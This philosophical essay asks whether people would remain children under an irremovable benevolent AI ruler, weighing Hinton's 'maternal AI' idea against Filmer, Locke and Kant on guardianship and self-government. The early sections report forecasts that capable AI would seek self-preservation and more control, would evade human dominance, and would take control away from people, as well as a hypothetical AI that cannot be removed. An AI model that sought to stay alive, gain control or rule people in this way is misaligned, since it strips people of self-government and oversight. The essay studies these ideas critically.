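# Would humanity stay a child under a benevolent AI? Tutelage and the developmental value of self-government

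## What would it mean for humanity to stay a child under a benevolent AI?

Tutelage is the condition of being under a guardian who has authority to make decisions for you, for your own good. Parents have this authority over young children, courts give it to the relatives of adults who can no longer manage their affairs, and despots and colonial powers have claimed it over whole peoples. Guardians may be kind or cruel, wise or foolish, but their decisions stand whether or not the people under them agree.

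Most people accept tutelage for young children but find it insulting for adults. Philosophers have long asked whether adults should still object to it if their guardian were very good. Immanuel Kant thought that people with guardians do not learn to use their own understanding, and John Stuart Mill thought that even a perfect despot would stunt his subjects. The perfect despot was long only a thought experiment, since no ruler came close. Now many researchers expect machines to surpass people at nearly every intellectual task, and some of them hope that such machines will look after humanity much as a parent looks after a child.

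### The AI as mother

The best-known form of this hope comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award and the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, and who left Google in 2023 and began to speak publicly about the dangers of AI. Egan, in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, reported for CNN on Hinton's talk at the Ai4 industry conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. Hinton said that technology companies were trying to keep people dominant over submissive machines, and that this would fail because machines much smarter than people would find ways around it. They might come to control people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with candy. He also expected any capable AI agent to develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, whatever its main goal. If people cannot outwit such a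 system, their remaining option is to shape what it cares about, and Hinton suggested building in "maternal instincts".

Hinton chose mothers because they are the only example he knows of a less intelligent creature controlling a more intelligent one, "a mother being controlled by her baby". In an interview with Zhao (2025), he explained that evolution had done a great deal to produce that control, making a mother unable to tolerate the sound of her baby crying. He added that he had held the view for only a few months. At Ai4 he had insisted that nothing else would do, saying "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me", but admitted that he did not know how anyone would build the instinct into a machine.

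By the following summer, the parental language cast AI as both parent and child. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings*, reports that Hinton, at the Sana AI Summit in New York, urged developers to make "beings that care about us" and complained that hardly anyone was trying. He also compared developers to parents who ought to supervise their child's reading, asking whether you would teach your child to read on the diaries of serial killers. Taken together, the two pictures suggest that people bring up the AI well so that it will later take care of them, with the roles reversing at some point in between.

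Hinton was still arguing for maternal AI in October 2026, at Starmus, a science festival in the Canary Islands. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), a dispatch from the Spanish news agency EFE, opens with the idea of an AI that is less like an obedient assistant and more like a mother programmed to care for a helpless baby. "We should make them so they really care about us," Hinton told *The Telegraph* during the festival. Otherwise, he added, "we're toast" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Nobel-Winning Computer Scientist Says AI Has Become Conscious*). *Geoffrey Hinton, uno de los padres de la IA* (Fabbretti, 2026) summarises his position as that AI should care about people even more than about itself. Hinton also told *The Telegraph* that present systems are already conscious, which many researchers reject. The maternal proposal probably does not depend on that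 claim, because a reliable disposition to protect people would keep them alive whether or not the machine felt anything.

Hinton himself has doubts about whether the disposition would be reliable. According to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*, which paraphrases EFE's report of the Starmus talk without quoting him on this point, he questioned whether developers could instil a protective drive that would last in systems able to modify their own code. He had sounded more hopeful a year earlier. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, quotes him predicting that most of the caring AI mothers "won't want to get rid of the maternal instinct", because they would not want people to die. This leaves open the possibility that some would. The reasoning is sensible, since an agent judges a proposed change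 to its motives by the motives it has now. A mother who could take a pill to stop loving her child would refuse it, because she would foresee what would happen to the child. But an AI that wanted to keep its concern for people might still lose it through a rewrite whose effects it did not foresee.

Other researchers have raised a different objection, questioning whether an AI with maternal instincts could exist. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whose reply Lichtenberg reports, denies that anyone is creating beings. He describes language models as interactive fiction, trained to predict the language of actual beings. The philosopher Paul Thagard argues that maternal care in humans depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. TechCentral.ie endorses Thagard's point and concludes that a machine could at best simulate caring, with no guarantee of how it would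 behave if its incentives changed. It adds that "maternal instinct" is itself a disputed and culturally loaded notion.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, received the proposal more favourably and saw it as a simplified version of a design he had advocated for years. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* explains that in this design, called "objective-driven AI", a system can act only to achieve the goals it has been given, within hard-wired guardrails. LeCun compares the guardrails to animal instincts and points out that parental instincts in nature include some deference to offspring. But one of his guardrails is subservience to humans, and Hinton proposed maternal instincts only because he expected subservience to fail. Emmett Shear, who was briefly interim head of OpenAI and now runs an AI alignment company, favours neither approach.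 In Egan's report, he recommends building collaborative relationships between people and AI instead of trying to instil human values.

Fei-Fei Li, another pioneer of the field and a longtime friend of Hinton's, gave the reply that matters most for the question of growing up. "I think that's the wrong way to frame it," she told CNN at the same conference. She called for "human-centered AI that preserves human dignity and human agency", and said that no human "should be asked or should choose to let go of our dignity". Li made these remarks in a conversation on stage and did not develop them into an argument, but hers is the only reply that would clearly still hold if the maternal AI could be built and worked exactly as Hinton hopes.

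A crying baby can get its mother up at night because she cares about it, but it has no say in where the family lives, how she spends the money or which doctor she trusts. When the doctor vaccinates it, it cries and she holds it still. So a humanity that "controlled" an AI the way a baby controls its mother might have no part in government. Hinton came close to saying this in an *Atlantic* interview of September 2026, reported in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026). He said that even a "very benevolent, superintelligent AI" would push people out of the way where its mission required it, and that if it were so much smarter than people, "a lot of the time it just will take control away from us", because that is how to get things done.

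He was forecasting this, not recommending it. Someone can also want an AI to care about people without wanting it to rule them, since a caring AI could give advice and leave the decisions to them. But an AI that cares a great deal about people, has far better judgment than they do, and sees urgent things going undone has an obvious reason to do more than advise.

### The test case

Suppose a society has a benevolent AI ruler, which makes the final decisions on law, public budgets and security. It decides well, so people are healthier, safer, richer and more fairly treated than they would have been under governments of their own. It also means well, in that it wants their good and does not use them for some further purpose. The people cannot remove it by election, lawsuit or revolt, but they live in comfort and largely as they please. They can say and publish what they like, including that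 the AI is wrong about taxes and should be removed. They choose their work, their partners and their religion, and they run their own households, choirs and football clubs.

In the test case, "final" means that nobody can refuse the AI's decisions. The AI may still hold hearings, conduct polls, and usually do what most people want. A parliament that always took a brilliant AI's advice would not be living under an AI ruler, because it could refuse the next piece of advice. The test case also assumes that the AI does not manage opinion by bribery or deceit, which would make free speech and private choice a sham.

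The test case includes these freedoms to make the question hard, since a ruler who silenced people would stunt them in ways that nobody disputes. With open debate, demanding jobs and clubs to run, people in the test case get practice in reasoning, in responsibility and even in deciding things together. They lack self-government, which means making the decisions that bind them collectively and being able to undo them. Anyone who thinks they will fail to grow up has to explain what self-government would have given them that the rest of their lives does not.

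The case has two versions, which differ in how the AI came to power. In the imposed version, it takes control without asking, perhaps for the reason Hinton gave. In the chosen version, the adults of the society debate honestly for years and then vote, by a large majority, to hand over the final decisions permanently. The transfer has to be permanent because if they could take the powers back at the next election, they would still be governing themselves, and the AI would be serving as an unusually able civil service.

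Paternalism is overriding or bypassing someone's choice for that person's own good. A friend who hides your cigarettes acts paternalistically, and so does a state that closes a dangerous beach to swimmers who know the danger. AI rule that is imposed is paternalistic from the start, because the AI bypasses people's choice about whether to have such a ruler. AI rule that is chosen by vote is a less clear case, because those who voted for the handover consented to it, at least until they changed their minds, but the outvoted minority and everyone born afterwards did not.

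After a century or so, hardly anyone who took part in the vote is alive, and people in the two versions live the same lives under the same ruler. They may tell different stories about how the AI's rule began, and those stories may matter to some extent. The vote may also affect whether the AI rules legitimately. But it is hard to see how a vote by one's great-grandparents could do much for one's own judgement or sense of responsibility. Li's remark applies to both versions, since she holds that people should neither be asked to give up their dignity nor choose to.

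### Three complaints against it

One complaint is that the arrangement may turn out badly. The AI might have subtly wrong values, or its values might drift as it rewrites itself, and people who cannot remove it cannot correct the mistake. Most public argument about advanced AI concerns such dangers. Hinton estimates the risk of human extinction through AI over the next few decades at between 10 and 20 per cent. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, recounts that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, dismisses the figure as "not grounded on science". Hinton replied that nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing.

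The test case assumes that the AI decides well and will go on doing so, which sets this complaint aside. The complaint might still be enough to settle whether anyone should build such a ruler. But if it were the only complaint, a sufficiently reliable AI would remove it completely, and no argument for self-government would remain. Assuming good rule lets us check whether there are other arguments. Nobody in the real world could be sure that the assumption held, though, so judging the test case harmless would not give us a reason to hand power to any actual machine.

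A different complaint is that the arrangement subjects people to a master. Philosophers call this domination, which means being subject to a power that could interfere in your choices without your control, whether or not it does. This objection applies from the start, however gentle the ruler, and would still apply if the subjects turned out wise and capable.

The remaining complaint, and the one at issue here, is that rule by the AI stops people from growing up. It rests on the developmental argument, the claim that self-government is valuable because taking part in it forms people's intellectual, practical and moral abilities. This complaint is easily confused with the one about mastery, but either can apply without the other. If the AI ruled for a single week and then vanished, people would have had a master, but nobody's development would have suffered. Islanders who had so much of everything,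 and so few quarrels, that they never faced a collective decision would have no master. Yet if growing up takes practice in governing, they would miss out on growing up just as the AI's subjects would.

"Staying a child" can refer to a status, having others decide for you, or to a condition, having undeveloped abilities. In childhood the condition usually explains the status, since parents decide because the child cannot yet do it well. Everyone in the test case is defined as having the status. Whether they also have the condition is an open question, since an adult under the AI could be a fine surgeon and a thoughtful parent. In the developmental argument, the explanation runs the other way, and people are unable to govern themselves because someone else has always done it for them.

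The complaint depends on two claims. The first is factual, that taking part in government develops abilities people would not get to the same degree from work, family life, argument and clubs. The second is about value, that lacking those abilities is a loss even when the AI takes care of everything they would have been used for. One can accept either claim and deny the other. A sceptic about the first might think that running a hospital ward teaches as much judgement as sitting on a town council. A sceptic about the second might compare political judgement with the skill of steering a ship by the stars, which was admirable while sailors needed it but which few people now mind lacking. If either sceptic is right, people in the test case may still object to having a master, but they cannot complain that the AI has wrongly kept them from growing up.

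## What justifies a parent's authority, and when does it end?

Rulers compared themselves to fathers long before anyone compared an AI to a mother. Sir Robert Filmer, an English royalist, based a theory of government on the comparison between kings and fathers in *Patriarcha, or the Natural Power of Kings*, written around 1640 and published in 1680. He opposed the view that people are born free and may choose who governs them. He argued that nobody is born free, because everybody is born subject to parents.

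Filmer's best evidence came from an opponent, the Jesuit Cardinal Bellarmine. Bellarmine defended natural freedom but had granted that if God had made many men out of the earth, each would have been a prince over his own descendants. Filmer thought this conceded his whole case. He argued that Adam ruled his children and, through them, their children, and that later kings either are the heirs of the first fathers or count as their heirs. This weakens the link to actual fatherhood, and by the end of the chapter little of it remains, since Filmer gives even a king who won his throne by election or usurpation the authority of a "supreme father".

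On Filmer's account, a subject never comes of age, and even a boy who inherits a crown "hath the right of a father over many a greyheaded multitude". Subjects can do nothing about a bad king either, because a father governs his family by no law but his own will, and no nation gives children a legal remedy for being governed unjustly. But Filmer also thought that the law of nature binds a father to do his best for his family, and that a king must likewise feed, clothe, instruct and defend his people. Filmer's king therefore has a duty of care that no subject can enforce, which makes him fairly similar to the benevolent AI ruler.

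Filmer also defended royal authority on the basis of expertise rather than fatherhood. People trust the humblest craftsman in his own craft, he wrote, so they should trust a prince far more in the "profound secrets of government". This is hard to reconcile with the boy king, who knows no such secrets. But a defender of AI rule would need a similar argument, since an AI can't claim authority as an ancestor, though it might really know more than its subjects.

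John Locke replied in the *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), which includes a chapter on parents, *Of Paternal Power*. He begins with the mother, whom Filmer had left out. He argues that if having children gives someone power over them, the mother has as much right to it as the father, and a power shared by two people does little to justify rule by one. Locke also doubts that having children gives parents much right to this power. A father who stops caring for his child loses his power over it, and a foster-father who takes the child in gains that power.

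Locke derives parents' authority from their duty to their children. Children cannot look after themselves, so their parents must keep them alive and educate them, which requires some authority. For Locke, being free means following your own will within the bounds of the law, which nobody can do without enough reason to know what the law requires. Until a child has that much reason, "he that understands for him must will for him too". English law in Locke's time presumed that people had it at twenty-one. Once a son has it, he is as free as his father, and for the same reason. Some people never acquire it because of severe mental disability, and Locke accepts that they will have guardians all their lives.

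Locke also denies that being better than other people gives anyone authority over them. Age, virtue and "excellency of parts" may put one person above another, he says, and we may owe a wise man honour or a benefactor more gratitude than we can ever repay, but none of this gives them a right to make laws for us. Asked when his son will be old enough to be free, he would answer, "just when his monarch is of age to govern." Until a king grows up, his mother, nurse and tutors direct him too. Locke thus holds ruler and ruled to the same standard, which a person either meets or does not.

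### What guardians owe the children they govern

Later in the *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke defines parental power as power to govern children for their own good until they come to the use of reason. But a guardian can serve a child's good, in the ordinary sense, without bringing the child closer to the use of reason. A father might give his daughter every comfort and still keep her from learning to handle money.

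The American philosopher Joel Feinberg explained what such a father does wrong. In a 1980 essay, he argued that children have a "right to an open future". A small child cannot yet use some rights, such as the right to choose a religion or an occupation. Feinberg thought that adults hold these rights in trust for the child, and that a parent can violate them by closing off the choices before the child is old enough to make them. One of his cases involved Amish parents who wanted to take their children out of school at about fourteen, which would have left them prepared for farm life and little else.

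People in the test case have an open future in most respects, since they can take up any career or faith, but they can never govern themselves. Whether that violates Feinberg's right to an open future depends on how much self-government matters, because every upbringing rules out some options and nobody has a right to all of them. If political judgement is like steering by the stars, a skill people can now do without, they lose little. Feinberg's right therefore cannot settle the matter by itself, although it does explain how a guardian could wrong a child who was happy throughout.

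In 1999 Tamar Schapiro, who works in the Kantian tradition, described childhood as a predicament. A young child has many wants but no settled principles for deciding which to act on, so its decisions are not yet fully its own. She compares this to a people that has not yet formed a government. In the meantime adults have to decide for the child, and they owe it to the child to help it out of the predicament and not to treat its dependence as its natural place. On her account, a person leaves childhood by forming settled views about how to live, even foolish ones, so a brilliant six-year-old who has not formed them is still a child.

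Even good parents have a kind of power that would be alarming anywhere else. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, quotes the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who calls someone who overrides your view of your interests with their own "an exemplar of domination". Parents do this routinely. Anca Gheaus accepted in 2021 that parents dominate their children, and argued that nobody can remove all domination from child-rearing without harming children too much. A society can only keep it to a minimum. Much of modern family law seems to fit her view. Schools, doctors and relatives can report concerns about a parent, and a court can remove the child, so Filmer's remark about remedies is out of date.

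The AI ruler has no court above it. Gheaus asks for the least domination that the child's needs allow, so a guardian's good conduct does not justify more power than those needs require. This is a reply to the objection that the AI needs no court because it decides well and parents often do not. If people could get most of the benefit of the AI's judgement while keeping the power to refuse it, the AI ruler would fail her test even if it never made a mistake.

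Together, these accounts place three conditions on a parent's authority: the child is below a competence threshold, the parent aims at the child's maturity, and the authority is temporary. A competence threshold is the level of ability at which people are entitled to decide for themselves, no matter how much more capable others are.

The AI ruler seems to fail the threshold condition from the start. The adults it rules had governed themselves before, less well than the AI does, but they collected taxes, tried criminals and changed their minds about bad laws, so it would be strange to say that they lacked the use of reason. In the chosen version, they also debated the handover honestly for years. If they were competent to make that decision, they were competent adults at the time, and if they were not, their vote can do little to justify the result. A competent person may still appoint someone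 to act for her later because she expects dementia to impair her abilities, but the voters in the test case are not described as expecting any such decline.

Whether the AI aims at its subjects' maturity depends on what maturity includes. A benevolent AI might well run excellent schools, but nobody would be preparing its subjects to govern, because they never will. The AI is much like a parent who teaches a son everything except how to live without his parent, and who therefore aims at the son's maturity only in part.

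The AI's rule also differs from a parent's because it is permanent by definition, although some people hope to build an AI that would step back. Locke describes how families could slide from temporary into permanent rule without noticing. In the first ages of the world, he supposes, grown children went on taking their quarrels to their father, and since he was kind and they trusted him, they "could have no desire to be out of their pupilage". He gradually became their king. Locke insists that such a father ruled by his children's tacit consent and not by right of fatherhood. He also denies that a father's agreement binds his descendants, who are by nature as free as he was. By the same reasoning, a generation that chose AI rule could not bind its descendants to it.

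The three conditions do not carry equal weight. Guardianship of an adult with a severe mental disability may last for life and may aim at comfort more than growth, yet few people object to it on those grounds. It is acceptable because the person is below the threshold and will stay there. So if ordinary adults really were below the threshold, and no education could lift them above it, the permanence of the AI's rule would not count for much against it.

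### Why an abler ruler does not make adults children

Parents' authority over children does not come from being cleverer, so adults would not fall below the threshold just because a superhuman AI was cleverer than them by at least as much as parents are cleverer than children. Suppose that engineers finish such an AI tonight and leave it running in a locked basement. Every adult is now less clever than something else in the world. If that were enough to make people wards, all adults would have become wards overnight, although nothing about them or their lives had changed.

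Basing authority on superior ability also gives the wrong results within families. A gifted girl of ten may reason better than her father, but she is still his ward because she barely understands what a debt is or how she will feel at thirty about what she wants now. When she is thirty and far cleverer than he is, she does not become his guardian. If superior ability justified authority, she would, and everyone except the ablest person alive would need a guardian.

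However, a threshold can look arbitrary. Gray (2020), in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, reports Stan Husi's objection to thresholds of moral status, which also applies to thresholds of competence. Rationality comes in degrees, yet someone just above the threshold would lose a great deal of standing if they became slightly less rational and gain none however much more rational they became. Husi finds this asymmetry too implausible to accept.

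A threshold of competence makes sense where a task requires a certain amount of ability and more makes little difference. Someone who can swim the width of a river gets across, as does a champion swimmer, while someone who can swim only half of it drowns. This reasoning works well for managing a household budget but less well for government, where a better health budget saves more lives and there is no point at which greater ability stops improving the results.

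So the threshold for government needs some other support, which might come from the purpose of recognising competence. Roberts (2018) argues that showing competence should earn people rights to non-interference, so that they can live by their own values. If so, a guardian's better judgement gives them no right to interfere, just as a neighbour's better taste gives them no right to decorate your house. Someone who thinks that authority exists only to produce good results will reject this. For them, the threshold was a rule of thumb for a world in which would-be guardians were hardly wiser than their wards and often robbed them, and neither reason for it applies in the test case. I doubt that any fact about children can decide between these views, since both imply the same treatment of children.

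Running your own life is also different from sharing in the government of other people's. A competent adult may refuse surgery on her own knee, but when she votes on hospital budgets she helps decide what care everyone can get. Being competent enough to make private decisions may not entitle her to a part in collective ones. Locke's argument still shows that the AI cannot claim a parent's authority merely because it is superior. It would need some other justification, such as consent or the results it produces, and Locke thought that power over adults required consent.

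A defender of AI rule could instead try to raise the threshold. Roberts requires more ability for riskier decisions, and den Hartogh (2016), in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, observes that people normally use such a variable standard. A patient may need much more understanding to refuse a transfusion than to refuse a plaster. Governments make the riskiest decisions, about wars, epidemics and perhaps AI itself, so the standard for taking part in those decisions might be extremely high.

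High stakes more plausibly call for more care than for ever greater competence. On this view, constitutions have second chambers, long debates and special majorities so that people can make risky decisions competently. If the competence required for self-government instead rose without limit as the stakes rose, no human being would ever have had enough of it, and all past governments would have consisted of children ruling other children. That view is possible, but it gives up the idea of a threshold that normal adults reach by growing up.

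### If the world becomes too hard for adults

The more serious problem with the threshold is that it can move while people stay the same. The philosopher Daniel Wikler raised this problem in a 1979 paper on people with mild intellectual disabilities. He asked what entitles people of normal intelligence to restrict their liberty, for instance by stopping them from signing contracts. If being cleverer is enough, then gifted people may restrict normal people in the same way. If the reason is instead that people with mild disabilities fall below a threshold, the position of that threshold depends partly on how hard society has made its tasks. Contracts and taxes could be simpler. If society were designed around less able people, more of its citizens would be competent, even though no one had become cleverer.

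Anthropologists have found something similar by comparing real societies. *Questions of Competence* examines how people are classified as competent or incompetent in seven places, including Greenland, Uganda and the United States, and argues that these classifications vary a good deal between cultures. A person classified as disabled in one society may attract no comment in another.

Wikler later applied this reasoning to people with enhanced minds, and argued that an enhanced majority could justify restricting everyone else for their own good. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* (Douglas, 2015) describes how this might happen in politics. Most people think adults had a right to build democratic institutions that children may not join and that some adults with cognitive disabilities cannot understand. Beings capable of much more sophisticated cooperation might then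 have a right to build institutions that ordinary people could not follow. Allen Buchanan, whose view Gray summarises, compares ordinary people to children playing Go Fish beside a table of bridge players. The children have the same moral status as the bridge players but cannot contribute to their game.

An AI could bring this about without meaning to. If AI systems negotiated most contracts, designed most medicines and ran a financial system whose rules changed every hour, adults who would have made good town council members in 1990 might have no idea what a proposed law would do. They would then be below the threshold for governing that society, and the AI could truthfully say that its claim to authority was not based on being cleverer than they are.

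I think this is the best case for treating adults as wards, but it depends on how the world became so hard. Suppose a man moves his family to a country where he is the only one of them who speaks the language, doesn't teach it to them, and then handles all their affairs because they can't. His wife does need help at the bank, but she can also blame him for that, and he should at least offer her lessons. Similarly, an AI ruler that had made its society unintelligible could hardly use that to justify ruling. This objection is weaker if nobody in particular is to blame, as when hundreds of companies and governments added to the complexity while competing with one another.

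People might also simplify the tasks. In the cases Wikler discussed, this would leave the majority worse off, since a complicated economy makes most people richer. Under an AI, simpler institutions would benefit nearly everyone, though people would have to give up some of the wealth and medicine that complexity had made possible. Buchanan's bridge players could object that they are entitled to enjoy their own game, but the benevolent AI ruler could not, because it is supposed to run society for people's good rather than its own enjoyment.

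Simplifying everything may be unnecessary. Replying to an extract from Wikler on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, a commenter named Sideways called the idea of a right to a simple society a straw man. The commenter wrote that adults with disabilities vote, marry and have careers in the complicated world as it is, provided they get the support they need. A blog comment is weak evidence, but the law has moved in the same direction. *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people* criticises the legal tradition of treating competence as all or nothing, and recommends limited guardianship, in which people lose authority only over the kinds of decision they cannot manage. On that principle, a people unable to regulate synthetic viruses would have a reason to let an AI do it, but no reason to let it run the schools and the criminal law as well.

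The other obvious form of support is an adviser without authority, but advice is often useless to a child. On the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, the philosopher Agnes Callard tells the economist Robin Hanson that her children sometimes offer never to play another video game if she will do something for them. She refuses because she expects them to regret the bargain or be unable to keep it. Warning them and leaving the choice to them would not protect them. Most adults can take such a warning into account, which is a large part of what makes them adults. Legislatures already depend on this ability. Hardly any member of a parliament could calculate the cost of a pension reform, but members can ask officials for the figure and then argue about whether pensioners or taxpayers should bear it.

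An AI's advice gets harder to check as the AI gets further ahead of the people it advises. They can compare a pension forecast with another forecast, or wait to see whether it comes true, but they may have no way to check a plan that rests on science they cannot follow. An adviser that chooses which options to present can also decide much of the outcome before anyone votes. Several independent AI advisers would help if they did not share the same errors. Even then, people might sometimes have to accept or reject a proposal without understanding it. They would still be better off than a ward, who cannot reject it at all, and they could insist on trying the plan in one town first.

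## What did Kant mean by self-incurred immaturity?

For Locke, children become free when they reach the use of reason. Immanuel Kant agreed, but he thought that most of the adults around him still let other people do their thinking, and he tried to explain why in a short 1784 essay. *Kant on Enlightenment*, a draft chapter for the Oxford Handbook of Kant, traces the essay to an exchange in a Berlin journal about whether marriage needed religion. One contributor, a clergyman named Zöllner, asked what enlightenment was, since people ought to know that before they tried to enlighten anyone.

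Kant, in *An Answer to the Question*, defined enlightenment as "the human being's emergence from his self-incurred minority". "Minority" translates *Unmündigkeit*, which other translators render as "immaturity" or, in Beck's *What is Enlightenment?*, "tutelage". Kant meant the inability, at any age, to use your own understanding without direction from someone else. The word is related to the German for "mouth", as is *Vormund*, the word for a guardian, who speaks for a ward in law.

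Kant calls immaturity self-incurred when people have enough understanding but lack the resolution and courage to use it. He says immaturity is also comfortable, because someone who has a book to understand for him, a pastor to have a conscience for him and a doctor to choose his diet can tell himself, "I need not think, if only I can pay."

Kant says people stay immature out of fear as well as laziness, and that their guardians encourage the fear. He compares the guardians to someone who keeps a child in a walking cart, a wheeled frame for toddlers, and then points out how dangerous it would be to walk alone. He says a few falls would teach the child to walk. This is an early form of the developmental argument, that people cannot do something because nobody has let them practise. Kant also assumes that people survive the falls, which was fair for reading theology without a pastor but does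 not hold for every decision a government makes.

*Kant on Enlightenment* distinguishes the walking cart from another of Kant's images, the leading-strings with which parents steered small children from behind. The walking cart represents not really thinking about a matter, as when a man believes whatever his pastor tells him without looking at the reasons. Leading-strings represent thinking but letting someone else direct it, as when a man works out that a tax is unjust but drops the thought when an official tells him not to argue.

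### Free to argue, bound to obey

Kant recommends free argument, rather than self-government, as the remedy for immaturity. For enlightenment "nothing is required but freedom", he writes, meaning the freedom to make public use of one's reason. He uses "public" and "private" in nearly the reverse of their modern senses. People use their reason publicly when they write as scholars for the whole reading world, and privately when they carry out the duties of a post. An officer on duty must obey an order he thinks foolish, and a citizen must pay a tax he thinks unjust, but both may publish their criticisms. A clergyman must teach his church's creed to his congregation, but as a scholar he may publish his objections to it.

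Frederick the Great of Prussia governed roughly on these terms, and Kant praised him for it, summing up his policy as "Argue as much as you will and about what you will; only obey!" Kant thought a free state would not dare to say this, because only a ruler with a large and disciplined army could let people argue without worrying about where it might lead.

The people in the test case live under the same terms as Frederick's subjects, but with a much better ruler. They have what Kant said people need to become enlightened. Kant's essay therefore gives less support to opponents of AI rule than its opening suggests.

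Kant expected free thinking to gradually make a people "capable of freedom in acting", and eventually to affect the principles of government too. Under the AI, the people might well become capable of freedom in acting, but they would never get to use it in government, so they would still have the status of children despite having the abilities of adults.

### The ban on binding later generations

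Kant asks whether a synod of clergymen could swear an oath to an unalterable creed, and so keep a permanent guardianship over its members and, through them, over the people. He calls such a contract "absolutely null and void", even if the highest powers in the land ratified it. He argues that one age may not prevent the next from extending its knowledge or correcting its errors, because such progress is humanity's "original vocation", so later generations may reject the agreement. A monarch has even less right to impose on a people what it may not decide for itself, so the ban also covers guardianship imposed by a ruler.

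Kant does allow a people to accept a fixed order for a short time while it waits for a better one, as long as everyone can publish criticisms of the order and the order can change once public understanding has advanced far enough. Similarly, a person may postpone enlightenment for a while but may not renounce it.

On a narrow reading, Kant's ban does not apply to the voters in the chosen version of the test case, because they have not stopped anyone from learning or voicing doubts. But Kant wanted later generations to be able to correct mistakes, and his temporary order lasts only until enough people see what is wrong with it. The AI arrangement would continue even if everybody came to see what was wrong with it. A defender might reply that a ruler who decides well will adopt any good proposal its subjects make. That may be true of taxes and hospitals, but the subjects could undo the handover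 itself only if the AI came to agree with them.

Locke objects to binding descendants because they have not consented, so his objection would lose most of its force if every eighteen-year-old freely agreed to AI rule. Kant's would not, because he denies that people may renounce enlightenment even for themselves. But a vote for AI rule renounces enlightenment only if growing up requires governing as well as thinking and arguing, and Kant does not argue in his essay that it does.

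### Paternal government

Nine years later, in *Theory and Practice* (1793), Kant objected to benevolent rulers on different grounds. He imagined a government as benevolent towards its people as a father is towards his children, and called it "the greatest conceivable despotism". Its subjects would have to rely on the ruler's judgement about how they ought to be happy, and on his kindness in wanting them to be happy at all. The objection holds even if the ruler judges well, because people have different ideas of happiness. Each may pursue their own as long as they leave others the same freedom, so nobody may force happiness on anyone else. *Despotism*, an entry in a lexicon of Kant's terms, explains that Kant's despot treats the country as property and the citizens as children, while a "patriotic" ruler treats them as independent people who can decide for themselves what makes them happy.

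This complaint is about having a master, and it is unclear how far it applies to the test case, where people run their own private lives. The AI's budgets will favour some ways of being happy over others, but every parliament's budget does that too.

Other parts of the 1793 essay support the case for rule by a benevolent AI. For Kant, a law is just if a whole people could possibly agree to it, even if they would probably refuse when asked. A careful AI could make sure that each of its laws passed this test. Kant also forbids all resistance to the head of state, even a tyrannical one, and leaves the people only "freedom of the pen". So he defends something close to an irremovable ruler with a free press. One of his arguments for the free press is that rulers make mistakes and need to hear about them, since a ruler who never erred would have to be "more than a human being". This argument is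 weaker if the ruler is a superhuman AI.

Kant does say that nobody can contract away all their rights, because the contract would remove the right to make contracts and so invalidate itself. But the voters in the test case keep most of their rights. The argument applies to them only if people cannot give up the right to a share in making the laws, and Kant denied that share to most of the population.

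### Whose fault is it?

According to Kant, a voter must be an adult man who is his own master and has some property, which can include a trade or skill. A tailor qualifies because he sells a finished coat, and a wig-maker also qualifies. The man who chops Kant's firewood does not, because he sells only his labour, and neither do domestic servants, shop assistants or barbers. Kant admitted that the line was hard to draw. Today his rule would probably disqualify most employees. People without a vote must obey laws they have no part in making, and those laws protect them as "co-beneficiaries". Everybody in the test case is in roughly this position.

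Kant therefore cannot say that people are unfree merely because they have no part in making the law. A modern Kantian who thinks Kant was wrong to exclude the woodcutter and the shop assistant from voting has a better objection to the AI than Kant had, because whatever entitles them to vote presumably entitles everyone else to vote too.

Kant's term "self-incurred" is hard to apply to women. In 1784 he put "the entire fair sex" among those who think it dangerous to grow up, but a Prussian wife could not speak for herself in legal business, however brave she was. *Kant on Enlightenment* finds that Kant had come closer to seeing this by the time of his *Anthropology* (1798), where he traced women's immaturity to the civil law. In 1797 he had written that women and other "passive citizens" could work their way up to full citizenship. On this later view, courage can end only some immaturity,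 and ending the rest requires a change in the law.

Johann Georg Hamann, a Königsberg writer and critic of Kant, had already made a broader complaint in a December 1784 letter to Christian Jacob Kraus. He placed the guilt for a person's immaturity "in the blindness of his guardian who pretends to see", as First Things' *Hamann, Kant, Enlightenment* quotes him, and thought it unfair to mock the laziness of the people such a guardian leads. Hamann rewrote Kant's definition so that the guardianship was self-incurred and true enlightenment meant leaving it. He thought wisdom begins with the fear of God, so he was not recommending independence from everyone.

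Freyenhagen (2026) asks whether Kant himself keeps to the claim that immaturity is self-incurred. Soon after making it, Kant writes that the individual cannot use his own understanding "because he was never allowed to make the attempt", and someone who was never allowed to try has not been lazy. Kant also says that guardians have made their charges dumb and implanted prejudices in them.

Commentators disagree about how much Kant blames individuals for their own immaturity. Gradirovsky (2023), in *Dare to Know, or the Gospel According to Kant*, reads him as unequivocally blaming each of us and not unjust institutions. *Kant on Enlightenment* allows that guardians contribute but makes the ward the main cause, because guardians would have no docility to exploit if people were not lazy or cowardly. This argument works well enough for a grown man who has got used to letting his pastor decide,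 but badly for someone raised under guardians, whose upbringing may have made him timid. It seems more accurate to say that immaturity can start as somebody else's fault and become your own once nobody is holding you back and you still won't try.

### Three ways of depending on an AI

If an AI takes power without asking, its subjects are like the Prussian wife. The constitution gives them no say, and courage would not change that, so their dependence is not self-incurred. The same is true of people born after a vote to give the AI power. Hamann's complaint fits their case only in part, because the guardian he describes pretends to see, while the AI really does. If the AI is at fault, it is because it never lets anyone else try to govern.

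People can rely lazily on AI without being ruled by it, and recent writers who apply Kant's essay to AI often have this kind of reliance in mind. ZNetwork's *Movements Need the Critical Thinking That AI Destroys* uses the passage about the book and the pastor to describe people who hand their thinking over to AI. It criticizes debates about AI and democracy for dwelling on who controls the data and neglecting the abilities people need to take part in democracy.

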